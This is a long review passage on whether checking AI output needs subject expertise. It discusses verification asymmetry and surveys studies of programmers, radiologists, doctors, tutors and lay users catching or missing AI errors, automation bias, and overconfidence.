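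## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

Premise 2, that checking takes expertise in the subject, is too broad, because a person can look up a citation without knowing anything about leases. How much a checker has to know depends on the kind of check the output allows.

A *bounded check*, such as substituting a solution back into its equation, has a fixed procedure and a definite end. An *open-ended check*, such as asking whether an analysis left out something important, has no fixed procedure, so the checker has to decide what to look for and when to stop. A bounded check isn't always conclusive. Osano classes a test that a probability lies between 0 and 1 as bounded, and many wrong probabilities would pass it.

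### Four outputs and what their checkers must know

Suppose a model reports that 8051 = 83 × 97. One multiplication confirms it. Finding the factors takes longer. Someone trying the primes in order would need 23 divisions to reach 83, unless they noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7². The checker has to know how to multiply, but doesn't need to know how the model found the answer. If the question asked for prime factors, the checker also has to confirm that 83 and 97 are prime, which takes a few short divisions.

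Suppose the model quotes a sentence from a court decision. A checker who knows where to find the official text can confirm that the quotation is genuine by searching for the words, without knowing any law. The quotation may still be misleading, because the sentence could come from a dissent or from a passage where the judge sets out an argument before rejecting it. To notice that, the checker has to read the surrounding pages and know something about how judges write.

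The third output is a function, a small piece of code that is supposed to decide whether a given year is a leap year. It returns "yes" for every year divisible by four. The programmer tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024, and it passes. But a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so the function is wrong about 1900 and 2100. Running the tests is a bounded check, but choosing which years to test is open-ended. Alperen Keles, who has written about verifying software, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system.

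Suppose an AI writes a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Someone who can't program but knows that 1900 had no 29 February can expose the fault by typing in that year. An excellent programmer who doesn't know the rule about century years could read every line of the code and approve it. The checker needs to know about calendars, but the person writing the function also needs to know how to program. Once somebody has pointed out the problem with 1900, anyone can confirm it. Confirming that the function has no other faults is harder, because the checker has to think of every kind of input that might cause one.

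Finally, suppose a model summarizes a patient's record for a new doctor. The summary correctly states that the patient has high blood pressure and that the previous doctor prescribed a certain drug in March. But it leaves out that the patient stopped taking the drug in April because it made them faint, so the new doctor might prescribe it again. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) uses a similar example to explain which checks a preset rule can handle. A rule can check the arithmetic of a dose, but judging whether a note captured what mattered, such as a drug the patient gave up because of side effects, takes someone who can read the source evidence against clinical criteria.

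Comparing each sentence with its source would reveal nothing wrong, just as with the lease summary that left out the tenant's right to leave early. To catch the omission, the checker has to read the whole record, know what the new doctor will use the summary for, and recognize which facts would change the treatment. This requires nearly all the knowledge needed to write a good summary, and most of the work. A checklist that asked about abandoned drugs would make finding this omission a bounded check, but someone who knew medicine would first have to put that question on the list.

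### Why checking is often easier

Someone solving a sudoku may try and abandon many numbers, while someone checking a finished grid only has to confirm that no row, column or box repeats one. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, generalizes this contrast. Roughly, a problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, any way of checking solutions can also be used to find them, by proposing candidates and testing each one. Finding is harder because this search can take many steps, and the P versus NP question is whether a computer can always avoid it.

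Checking an answer can be vastly easier than producing it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of RSA encryption, which relies on a problem whose solution takes a split second to verify but is practically impossible to find. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable if verifying a solution is far easier than generating one.

Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the AI model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to find an answer on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, but only 18 to verify one. According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul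 Christiano holds the broader view that verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense.

Checkers also have the advantage of being able to reject whatever they can't follow. A programmer who receives a tangled function doesn't have to work out whether it is correct, because they can ask for a simpler one. This works well when an answer is visibly hard to follow, but it wouldn't have helped the new doctor, whose summary was short and clear.

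The argument from complexity is about how much searching a task takes, whereas premise 2 is about knowledge. A sudoku's solver and its checker know the same rules, but checking is easier because the solver has already done the searching. When a task is hard mainly because the writer has to know which facts matter, a finished draft saves the checker much less work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar pattern in AI models. Sudoku puzzles were easier to verify than to solve, but verifying an answer to a factual question took essentially the same knowledge as giving it. A person with the court decision open can check the quotation against the text instead of relying on memory.

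In sudoku, a completed grid quickly proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows an equally quick way to prove that a very large puzzle has none. The claim that a summary leaves out nothing important is more like the claim that a puzzle has no solution. One counterexample refutes it, but confirming it requires ruling out every possibility. Similarly, the layperson trying out Instagram can see that photos load, but not that the site is free of security holes.

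Wei recognizes that checking an answer doesn't always take less work than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. These examples don't all support premise 2, because a check can take a lot of time or work without requiring much expertise. Adding 900-digit numbers takes patience, and even a nutritionist would have to wait for the results of the diet. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into "easy" and "hard" to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, because the hard tasks have so little in common.

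Some outputs are hard to check because people want different things from them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if evaluators disagree about which outputs are correct, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same output can be right every time. A medical summary complete enough for an insurer may be dangerous for a surgeon to rely on. A medical expert can't say whether the summary is fit for use without knowing which of them will read it.

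### Whether the checker needs the producer's expertise

In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang takes the opposite view from Cook and Wei, arguing that people can't reliably verify an output if they took no part in producing it. Taken literally, this is false. Someone who didn't factor 8051 can verify the factors, and a statistician can find mistakes in a colleague's analysis. Zhang's examples suggest a more plausible claim, that people can't check a kind of work they have never done.

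Zhang doubts that a researcher who has never coded interviews (read transcripts and labelled their themes) could tell whether an AI's list of themes captured the right ideas. This is convincing, because a list can describe many passages accurately and still miss what the people interviewed cared about most. Zhang also thinks that a researcher who has never calculated a variance inflation factor by hand couldn't judge whether the AI's checks for overlap between variables suited the data. The factor measures how far one variable in a statistical model overlaps with the others. This example is less convincing, because the researcher needs to understand what the factor means and when it misleads, and doing the arithmetic is only one way to learn that.

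Zhang's best example is difference-in-differences. To estimate the effect of a new law, a researcher compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted the law with how it changed in places that didn't. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. An AI can write code that does the calculation correctly, but if a large factory closed in one of the places that adopted the law, the estimate may be badly wrong. To notice this, the checker has to understand the assumption and know something about the places, but doesn't have to be able to write the code.

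Osano limits the claim to open-ended checks, but adds that these may require even more competence than doing the work, because "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid". One of Osano's examples is a lake whose managers want to know how many fish they can safely catch. In a standard model, the stock P changes at the rate

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) − H,

where r is the natural growth rate, K is the largest stock the lake can support, and H is the yearly catch. The stock grows fastest when it is half of K, and at that point it adds rK/4 a year, so this is the largest catch it can sustain. If r is 0.4 and K is 10,000 tonnes, the answer is 1,000 tonnes a year.

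A student can confirm in a minute that this arithmetic is right, but the advice is still dangerous. If the true growth rate is 0.36, the stock can add at most 900 tonnes a year, so a catch of 1,000 tonnes will eventually wipe it out, whatever its starting size. Even if 0.4 is correct, one bad year could push the stock below half of K, where it grows too slowly to replace the catch. Osano recommends a range below the maximum and believes that only a student who had built the analysis could see why the single figure was unsafe. That claim is too strong, because a fisheries officer who had never solved a differential equation might object just as quickly, having seen stock surveys turn out wrong before.

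For mathematical proofs, Osano cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates judged whether a purported proof proved its theorem. Their accuracy could be poor, and they sometimes relied on surface features such as format and the use of symbols. This shows that many students lack the skill to check a proof, but not that they would need to write proofs to acquire it, and Osano doesn't claim that they would. The proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose. If someone writes a proof in a fully formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm each step mechanically, which makes the check bounded.

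*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides only weak evidence against Osano. It had three AI models check their own solutions to open-ended problems in advanced mathematics. With few exceptions, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had got right. But a model that approved every step would judge accurately exactly the share it had got right. The result therefore shows only that the models checked better than they would have by approving everything, which is a low standard for calling checking easier than producing.

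### Critics, editors and examiners

Checking work doesn't take the same ability as producing it. A restaurant critic can tell that the fish is overcooked without being able to run the kitchen. Editors improve novels they couldn't have written, and examiners fail doctoral theses on questions they have never studied.

They are good evidence against that strong claim, but they don't all have the same kind of knowledge. The critic can judge a meal by tasting it, because it is supposed to taste good to the people who eat it. But the critic wouldn't notice by tasting that the kitchen had stored the fish at an unsafe temperature. To look for that error, an inspector has to know how food spoils and which precautions kitchens skip.

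An editor can find a dull chapter, or a character whose age changes between pages, because the evidence is in the manuscript. The same editor may not notice that a history of the Ottoman navy leaves out the most important battle, so a careful publisher will send it to a historian. Examiners and peer reviewers can often spot such omissions, even in work they couldn't have produced themselves, but most of them have done research of their own. Their success therefore doesn't show that someone who had never produced anything similar could check the work well.

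### Whether people can learn to judge without producing

The experience of the sociologist Harry Collins is unusually good evidence that people can judge work they can't do themselves, at least up to a point. Collins spent nearly a decade among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and became fluent in the language of their field without being able to do the work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this *interactional expertise*. They think that peer reviewers, managers of technical projects and sports coaches who never played rely on it too.

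An argument Collins had in 2000 shows how far this could go. Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, told him that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise far enough, and that the full-size detector's 4-kilometre length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the larger detector needed to get enough light. It hadn't. Collins then asked whether power recycling might add noise that the prototype's results didn't include. Barish agreed that it could, but considered this a technical problem, not a fundamental one.

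Collins had noticed something missing from an expert's argument, which is what an open-ended check requires. But he hadn't found the weakness entirely by himself, because he drew on the objections of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist. He later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis and ended up disagreeing with the physicists. Collins and Evans call that attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

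Collins also passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test in which judges compared answers to technical questions. The rules banned mathematical questions, and the organizers edited the answers to remove obvious differences of style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, objects that mathematics is central to the work. Its reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass the test, because the experience of doing physics would count for more. The objection is strong if the task is checking, because many errors in a physics paper are in the calculations and the test excluded mathematics. The test showed that Collins could talk like a physicist, but it did not ask him to find a mistake in a flawed paper.

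Other critics, Ribeiro and Lima, argue that all deep understanding depends on practice. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that a person can understand tennis without playing it, although there would be no language of tennis if nobody played. They had earlier called such expertise "parasitical", because it would fade or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work. They say this idea still needs testing. If it is right, a few lawyers could learn to check memos by spending years with colleagues who write them, but a profession that had handed all its drafting to AI would have no such colleagues left. Even for those few lawyers, a decade of close contact would hardly be easier than learning by drafting memos.

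Some teachers are trying a more direct method. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about computing courses, describes assignments in which students test, criticize and repair code that an AI wrote. It calls it a "wager" that judgment about code survives as a skill when students no longer write any. The teachers' questions show two of the difficulties. AI does so well on introductory topics that beginners find little to criticize, and students can ask an AI to write the criticism too. Repairing code also involves writing some, so a student's success wouldn't prove that people can learn to judge code without writing any.

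Producing work for years doesn't guarantee good judgment either. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites research in which experts tended to do poorly in fields such as long-range political prediction, while forecasters who used structured methods and regularly calibrated their judgments did much better. This suggests that practice teaches people to recognize errors mainly when they find out which of their judgments were wrong. People who review others' work might get that feedback too, so producing work may be the usual but not the only way to learn to check it.

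### Where premise 2 holds

A more accurate version of Premise 2 is that checking an output takes expertise in the subject when an important error could pass every bounded check the checker has. That expertise means knowing what could go wrong and what the output is for. It overlaps with the ability to produce the output, but a person can have enough of it to check the output without being able to do the whole job.

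On this version, the premise is false for the factors of a number, sudoku grids, solutions to equations and whether a quotation exists. It is true for most legal analysis, clinical summaries, research designs and mathematical models of the real world, and for code when nobody has worked out which cases the tests need to cover. Tests, answer keys and checklists can make it false for an output in this second group, for the person using them, if someone with the expertise wrote them.

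Checking may also require expertise most often where models are least reliable. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training depends on scoring a model's attempts quickly and accurately. If so, models will improve fastest at work that people with little expertise can check, and will keep making mistakes longest in work that only someone who knows the subject can judge.

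## How well novices and experts detect AI errors

In most experiments that compare experts in a subject with novices, the experts catch more of an AI's mistakes, as expected if open-ended checks take expertise. But experts also miss many errors and sometimes reject correct answers.

### Programmers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* studied 36 people as they each built six small Python functions with an AI coding agent. One was the billing program that ignored refunds. In each of two rounds, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed the automatic checks for a third. Participants had to pass those checks before moving on, but the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

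Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. Those who rated their Python skills higher tended to do better.

| Skill in Python | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Each person faced only two silent defects, so the rates amount to about 2 of 12 defects for beginners and 8 of 14 for advanced programmers. The upward trend was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). Participants couldn't have raised these rates just by being more suspicious, though, because a defect counted only if they fixed it.

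People who often handed multistep jobs to an AI agent didn't fix measurably more defects than people who rarely did, so practice with agents apparently didn't make up for weak programming skills. Success depended heavily on the defect, however. Participants fixed 75 percent of the billing defects but only 8 percent of those in a task called Conflicts.

The researchers also traced what went wrong in the 43 cases where a silent defect survived.

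| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested for any particular fault. When participants did produce evidence of the defect, they recognized the problem in 30 of 35 cases. The hard part was thinking of the right test. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't mix capital and small letters, which the program was supposed to treat alike. The participant tried a mix, and the program failed. Choosing better tests is the most natural explanation for why advanced programmers did better, but the breakdown combines all skill levels, so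 it can't prove this.

Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and the weaker programmers weren't correspondingly less confident. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Some of that difference may reflect the extra work of fixing it.

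After participants saw how their three first-round programs had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8 percent to 51.4 percent in the second round. They were equally likely to do extra checks in both rounds but recognized far more defects in the second. One said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Programming skill doesn't improve much in one sitting, so some participants who missed defects in the first round were probably able to find them but checked carelessly or chose the wrong checks. Familiarity with this type of task may also explain part of the improvement. Still, the 24-point gain between rounds is more than half the 40-point gap between beginners and advanced programmers.

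A visible failure may have had a similar but briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the automatic checks had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases involved six people, so they only hint that alertness fades after a single success.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

The programmers had to look for defects without being told where they might be, whereas a radiologist who reads a scan with an AI often gets a specific suggestion. A wrong suggestion can lead the radiologist to misread a scan they would otherwise have read correctly.

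For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. A simulated AI suggested a grade for each mammogram, and the researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists at three levels of experience graded correctly.

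| Experience | AI's suggestion correct | AI's suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to how accurately radiologists graded mammograms when the AI's advice was right. A hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would conclude that inexperienced radiologists using AI were as good as very experienced ones. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists graded more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but they still graded over half incorrectly.

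These figures compare how radiologists did with right and wrong advice, but not how they did without advice, so they might have misjudged some of the mammograms on their own. Clinics are also unlikely to use an AI that is wrong 30 percent of the time, and radiologists may respond differently when errors are rarer.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Without AI, the inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings of these scans. With the AI's false alarm, they did so in only 7. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers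 stayed at 19.

Without the AI, the inexperienced readers were as likely as the very experienced ones to recognize these scans as harmless. The two groups differed only when the AI disagreed with them. This looks more like automation bias than an inability to read the scans, although a reader who knows more about harmless variations presumably finds it easier to dismiss a false alarm. Each level had only three readers, so one unusually trusting or stubborn person could have changed the result considerably.

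Using a language model can also hide differences in experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. The doctors were in four groups of seven, from those just out of residency to senior blood specialists. They first answered alone, then saw a model's suggested diagnoses, and finally read its reasoning. Working alone, the specialists did significantly better than the other doctors. Once everyone had seen the suggestions, the groups no longer differed significantly.

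The less experienced doctors had caught up because the model often supplied the right diagnosis, but this doesn't show that they could tell when it was wrong. When its suggestions were misleading, doctors' scores usually stayed the same or fell, and reading the reasoning didn't help. An unchanged score could mean that a doctor had kept a correct diagnosis. With seven doctors per group and five patients, the experiment was also too small to show whether specialists resisted misleading suggestions better than the others.

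### When experts reject correct advice

Someone who distrusts an AI will catch more of its errors but may also throw away good answers. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this with 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel who weren't tutors. Everyone first read guidelines on how to praise students effectively, for instance by crediting effort instead of talent. They then judged whether examples of praise met the guidelines. In most rounds they also saw an AI's verdict, which was right 80 percent of the time.

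When the AI gave its verdict without an explanation, the tutors accepted 66 percent of its wrong verdicts, compared with 75.5 percent for the non-tutors. But the tutors also rejected more of its correct verdicts, 20.6 percent compared with 13.4 percent.

| Correct judgments | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Total (100 cases) | 70.3 | 74.2 |

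The non-tutors did better overall because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so trusting it was usually the correct choice. The tutors did 9.5 percentage points better than the non-tutors when the AI was wrong and 7.2 points worse when it was right. At those rates, the tutors would do better overall only if the AI were wrong more than about 43 percent of the time.

The experiment shows what happens when one group is more skeptical than another, but it provides little evidence about groups that differ in knowledge, so it doesn't show that expertise makes people worse checkers. Without AI, the tutors judged 69.6 percent of the examples correctly and the non-tutors 71.4 percent, so the tutors had no advantage in this task to begin with. They were also much younger, 22 on average compared with 39.

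Both groups would have scored higher by copying the AI every time, and Chen and colleagues question whether such decisions need a person. The answer depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does. Accepting a bad lease memo may cost a law firm far more than sending back a good one, so a lawyer who catches more bad memos can be worth having even if they make more mistakes overall.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, and said how much they agreed with each. The researchers had planted 26 errors by changing the AI's scores by at least two points. Participants disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors (hits) and 10 percent of the AI's correct scores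 (false alarms). They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale. The study had no comparison group of novices.

The teachers could change their own scores after seeing the AI's, but they did so for only 21 percent of their ratings where the AI's score was a seeded error and 17 percent where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their own rating. But a teacher who has already given a sensible score should keep it when the AI's score is wrong, so the low rate of changes in those cases may be a good sign. Reluctance to change does more harm when the AI is right and the teacher is wrong. Where the researchers hadn't altered the AI's score, seeing it reduced the teachers' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and they might have improved more if they had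 changed their scores more readily.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors may have rejected its correct answers, or their prompts may have produced worse answers than it gave alone.

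### What expertise supplies

An expert often notices an error because the output doesn't match what they expected to see. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied how scientists judge a language model's answers to questions about papers they had written. One question was how a team had tested an array of microphones before using it. The answer was accurate as far as it went, but a scientist saw that it left out the main test, which produced most of what the team learned. A model developer who read the same answer noticed that important information was missing but not that the sequence of tests was wrong.

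Another scientist asked what a safety system that works only in crashes does during "nominal operation", meaning normal use. The model's answer didn't account for the fact that a crash isn't normal use. A third scientist, an expert in optics, asked how manufacturers make a certain type of optical component and got a description of its properties and uses. Almost everything in the description was true, but it didn't answer the question.

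Doctors have similar expectations. Sánchez describes "illness scripts", mental patterns that link a disease to its symptoms, how it develops and who is likely to get it. A doctor who has such a script can notice when a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit, much as students who knew how long people live could reject a calculator's answer that someone was 114.

A checker who knows what to expect can recognize a wrong answer on the page, but finding a silent defect in code also requires knowing which faults are likely. Someone who has worked on billing software would probably think to test refunds early, while a beginner might test several ordinary charges, get the right total each time and feel reassured.

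This knowledge doesn't extend far beyond a person's own subject. One of the videos in the *EduPanel* experiment explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator said that DNA is copied during the first phase of meiosis, but the cell copies its DNA before meiosis begins. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The researchers also left out seeded errors that viewers could detect only with knowledge from outside the video. If the test had included them, the teachers would probably have caught fewer than 44 percent of the errors.

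Experts can also overlook errors that anyone could find with a simple procedure. All ten scientists in the second part of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study noticed incomplete answers without prompting, but they overlooked some invented details and citation errors until the researchers gave them a list of error types to look for. The scientists knew the papers better than almost any real user would, and the model was small, so the study is better evidence of how experts check than of how many errors they catch.

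There is less evidence about lawyers. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomized experiment in which about 100 upper-level law students synthesized source materials, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. The tasks closely resemble a junior lawyer's work, but all the participants were students. We can only infer from studies of programmers and doctors whether experienced lawyers would catch more of a model's errors, and how many more.

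### What expertise doesn't prevent

Doctors who know that AI makes mistakes can still be misled by its bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

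The doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given advice with errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The training didn't eliminate the damage. It may have reduced it, but the study had no untrained doctors for comparison.

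Asking the AI to explain itself might help experts catch its errors, since they could look for flaws in the reasoning. The best evidence for this comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists, who had almost 14 years of medical experience on average. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, with its natural errors left in. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

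Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, though, because GPT-4 diagnosed 80 percent of the cases correctly when it explained its steps and 75 percent when it didn't. But the doctors diagnosing rare blood diseases did not improve significantly when they read the model's reasoning after seeing its suggestions. In the tutoring experiment, written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong.

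Even a checker who judges the evidence correctly may not act on that judgment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which radiology residents assessed breast scans using risk estimates from a language model. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and recommended the patient's next step. In cases where the estimate was wrong but the resident still chose the right category, the resident changed the recommendation to follow the estimate 19.4 percent of the time. Scoring only the category would have counted those cases as successes, even though the patients would have received the wrong care.

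## Knowing when an output needs checking

People find an error only if they decide to look for it and keep looking long enough. Suppose a partner at the law firm checks only one memo in four, picked at random, and catches 80 percent of the bad ones they check. The partner catches 20 percent of all the bad memos. A junior lawyer who knows much less but reads every memo and catches 30 percent of the bad ones does better.

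*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false answers from AI. It distinguishes *skepticism* (recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking) from *verification* (comparing it with another source) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. When a participant accepts a false answer, it's often unclear whether they never doubted it or checked it and found nothing wrong.

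The review is mainly about chatbots that organizations provide, but Blanchard and colleagues found little direct research on these and drew mostly on related settings, such as AI search and quizzes. Customers have reason to trust a company's own chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer while the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible. Customers can hardly be expected to check the chatbot's answers against the rest of the website.

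### Fluent answers

A language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, and fluency makes text seem true. According to *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023), ease of reading can also raise people's confidence, and confident people spend less time thinking an answer over and are less likely to change their minds.

Stein argues that readers who don't know the subject judge an answer by its appearance. A hiring manager, for example, may trust an AI's ranking of job applicants because a ranking feels objective.

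In research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers (UC Irvine, 2025), people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. They judged it better when an answer's wording reflected the model's actual uncertainty. In research that Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong answers that cited sources, which readers can look up. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as in the tutoring experiment, and may only make an answer feel complete.

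### Thinking one knows the answer

People who know little about a subject have trouble judging how little they know, because it takes knowledge to notice a gap. The programmers who missed silent defects were still mostly confident in their code.

AI can make this problem worse. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. Some also had access to an AI's advice.

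The researchers wanted that advice to be wrong, so they chose minor details that online text rarely mentions. A model trained mostly on such text would be likely to invent an answer. They also used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. Three leading models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly but got the question about the vehicle wrong. In the first experiment, participants could put the questions to Step 3.5 Flash themselves. In the others, participants saw wrong answers that the researchers had saved from it.

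In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, while people with access to it declined 3 percent. Across the groups with no money at stake, AI also lowered the share of questions people got right from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. Since the AI users attempted more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have missed questions they would have answered correctly without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI raised the average from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

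The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who has usually found AI reliable about films could sensibly take its word, so the experiments show that people failed to recognize an exception, not that they were foolish to trust AI in general. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right.

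In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing, so answering made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, AI users playing for money reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so many of them presumably expected to gain by answering. But they got only 17 percent of the questions right and declined 2 percent, so they lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for people without AI.

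Even these small sums led AI users to get more questions right in all three experiments, and to ask for advice less often when asking was optional. Some of them could evidently do better than the AI when they had a reason to try.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Some kinds of confidence seem to go with more care. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and said they had thought critically about 59 percent of them. Critical thinking could mean clarifying a goal or improving a prompt, as well as checking the result. For each task, they also rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

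People with more confidence in the AI were less likely to report critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the output, were more likely to report it. General trust in AI made no significant difference. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) concludes that the effect of confidence depends on what a person is confident about. The film experiments measured people's confidence in answers that often came from the AI, which may be quite different from the confidence of someone who could have done the task alone.

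These findings all rely on self-reports, though. The researchers didn't watch anyone work or test whether people found errors, and participants who think highly of their own skills may describe more of what they do as critical thinking. The survey also can't distinguish misplaced confidence in AI from justified confidence. A worker who doesn't check a task that the AI nearly always gets right may be making a good decision.

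### Why people miss rare errors

People who do look for errors may still miss them because they don't expect to find any. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff too.

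Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people remain about as good at telling them from other objects but want stronger evidence before reporting one. As a result, they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. A leading theory adds a second threshold, for how long people search before they give up. Deciding when to stop matters especially in open-ended checks, where no procedure sets a stopping point.

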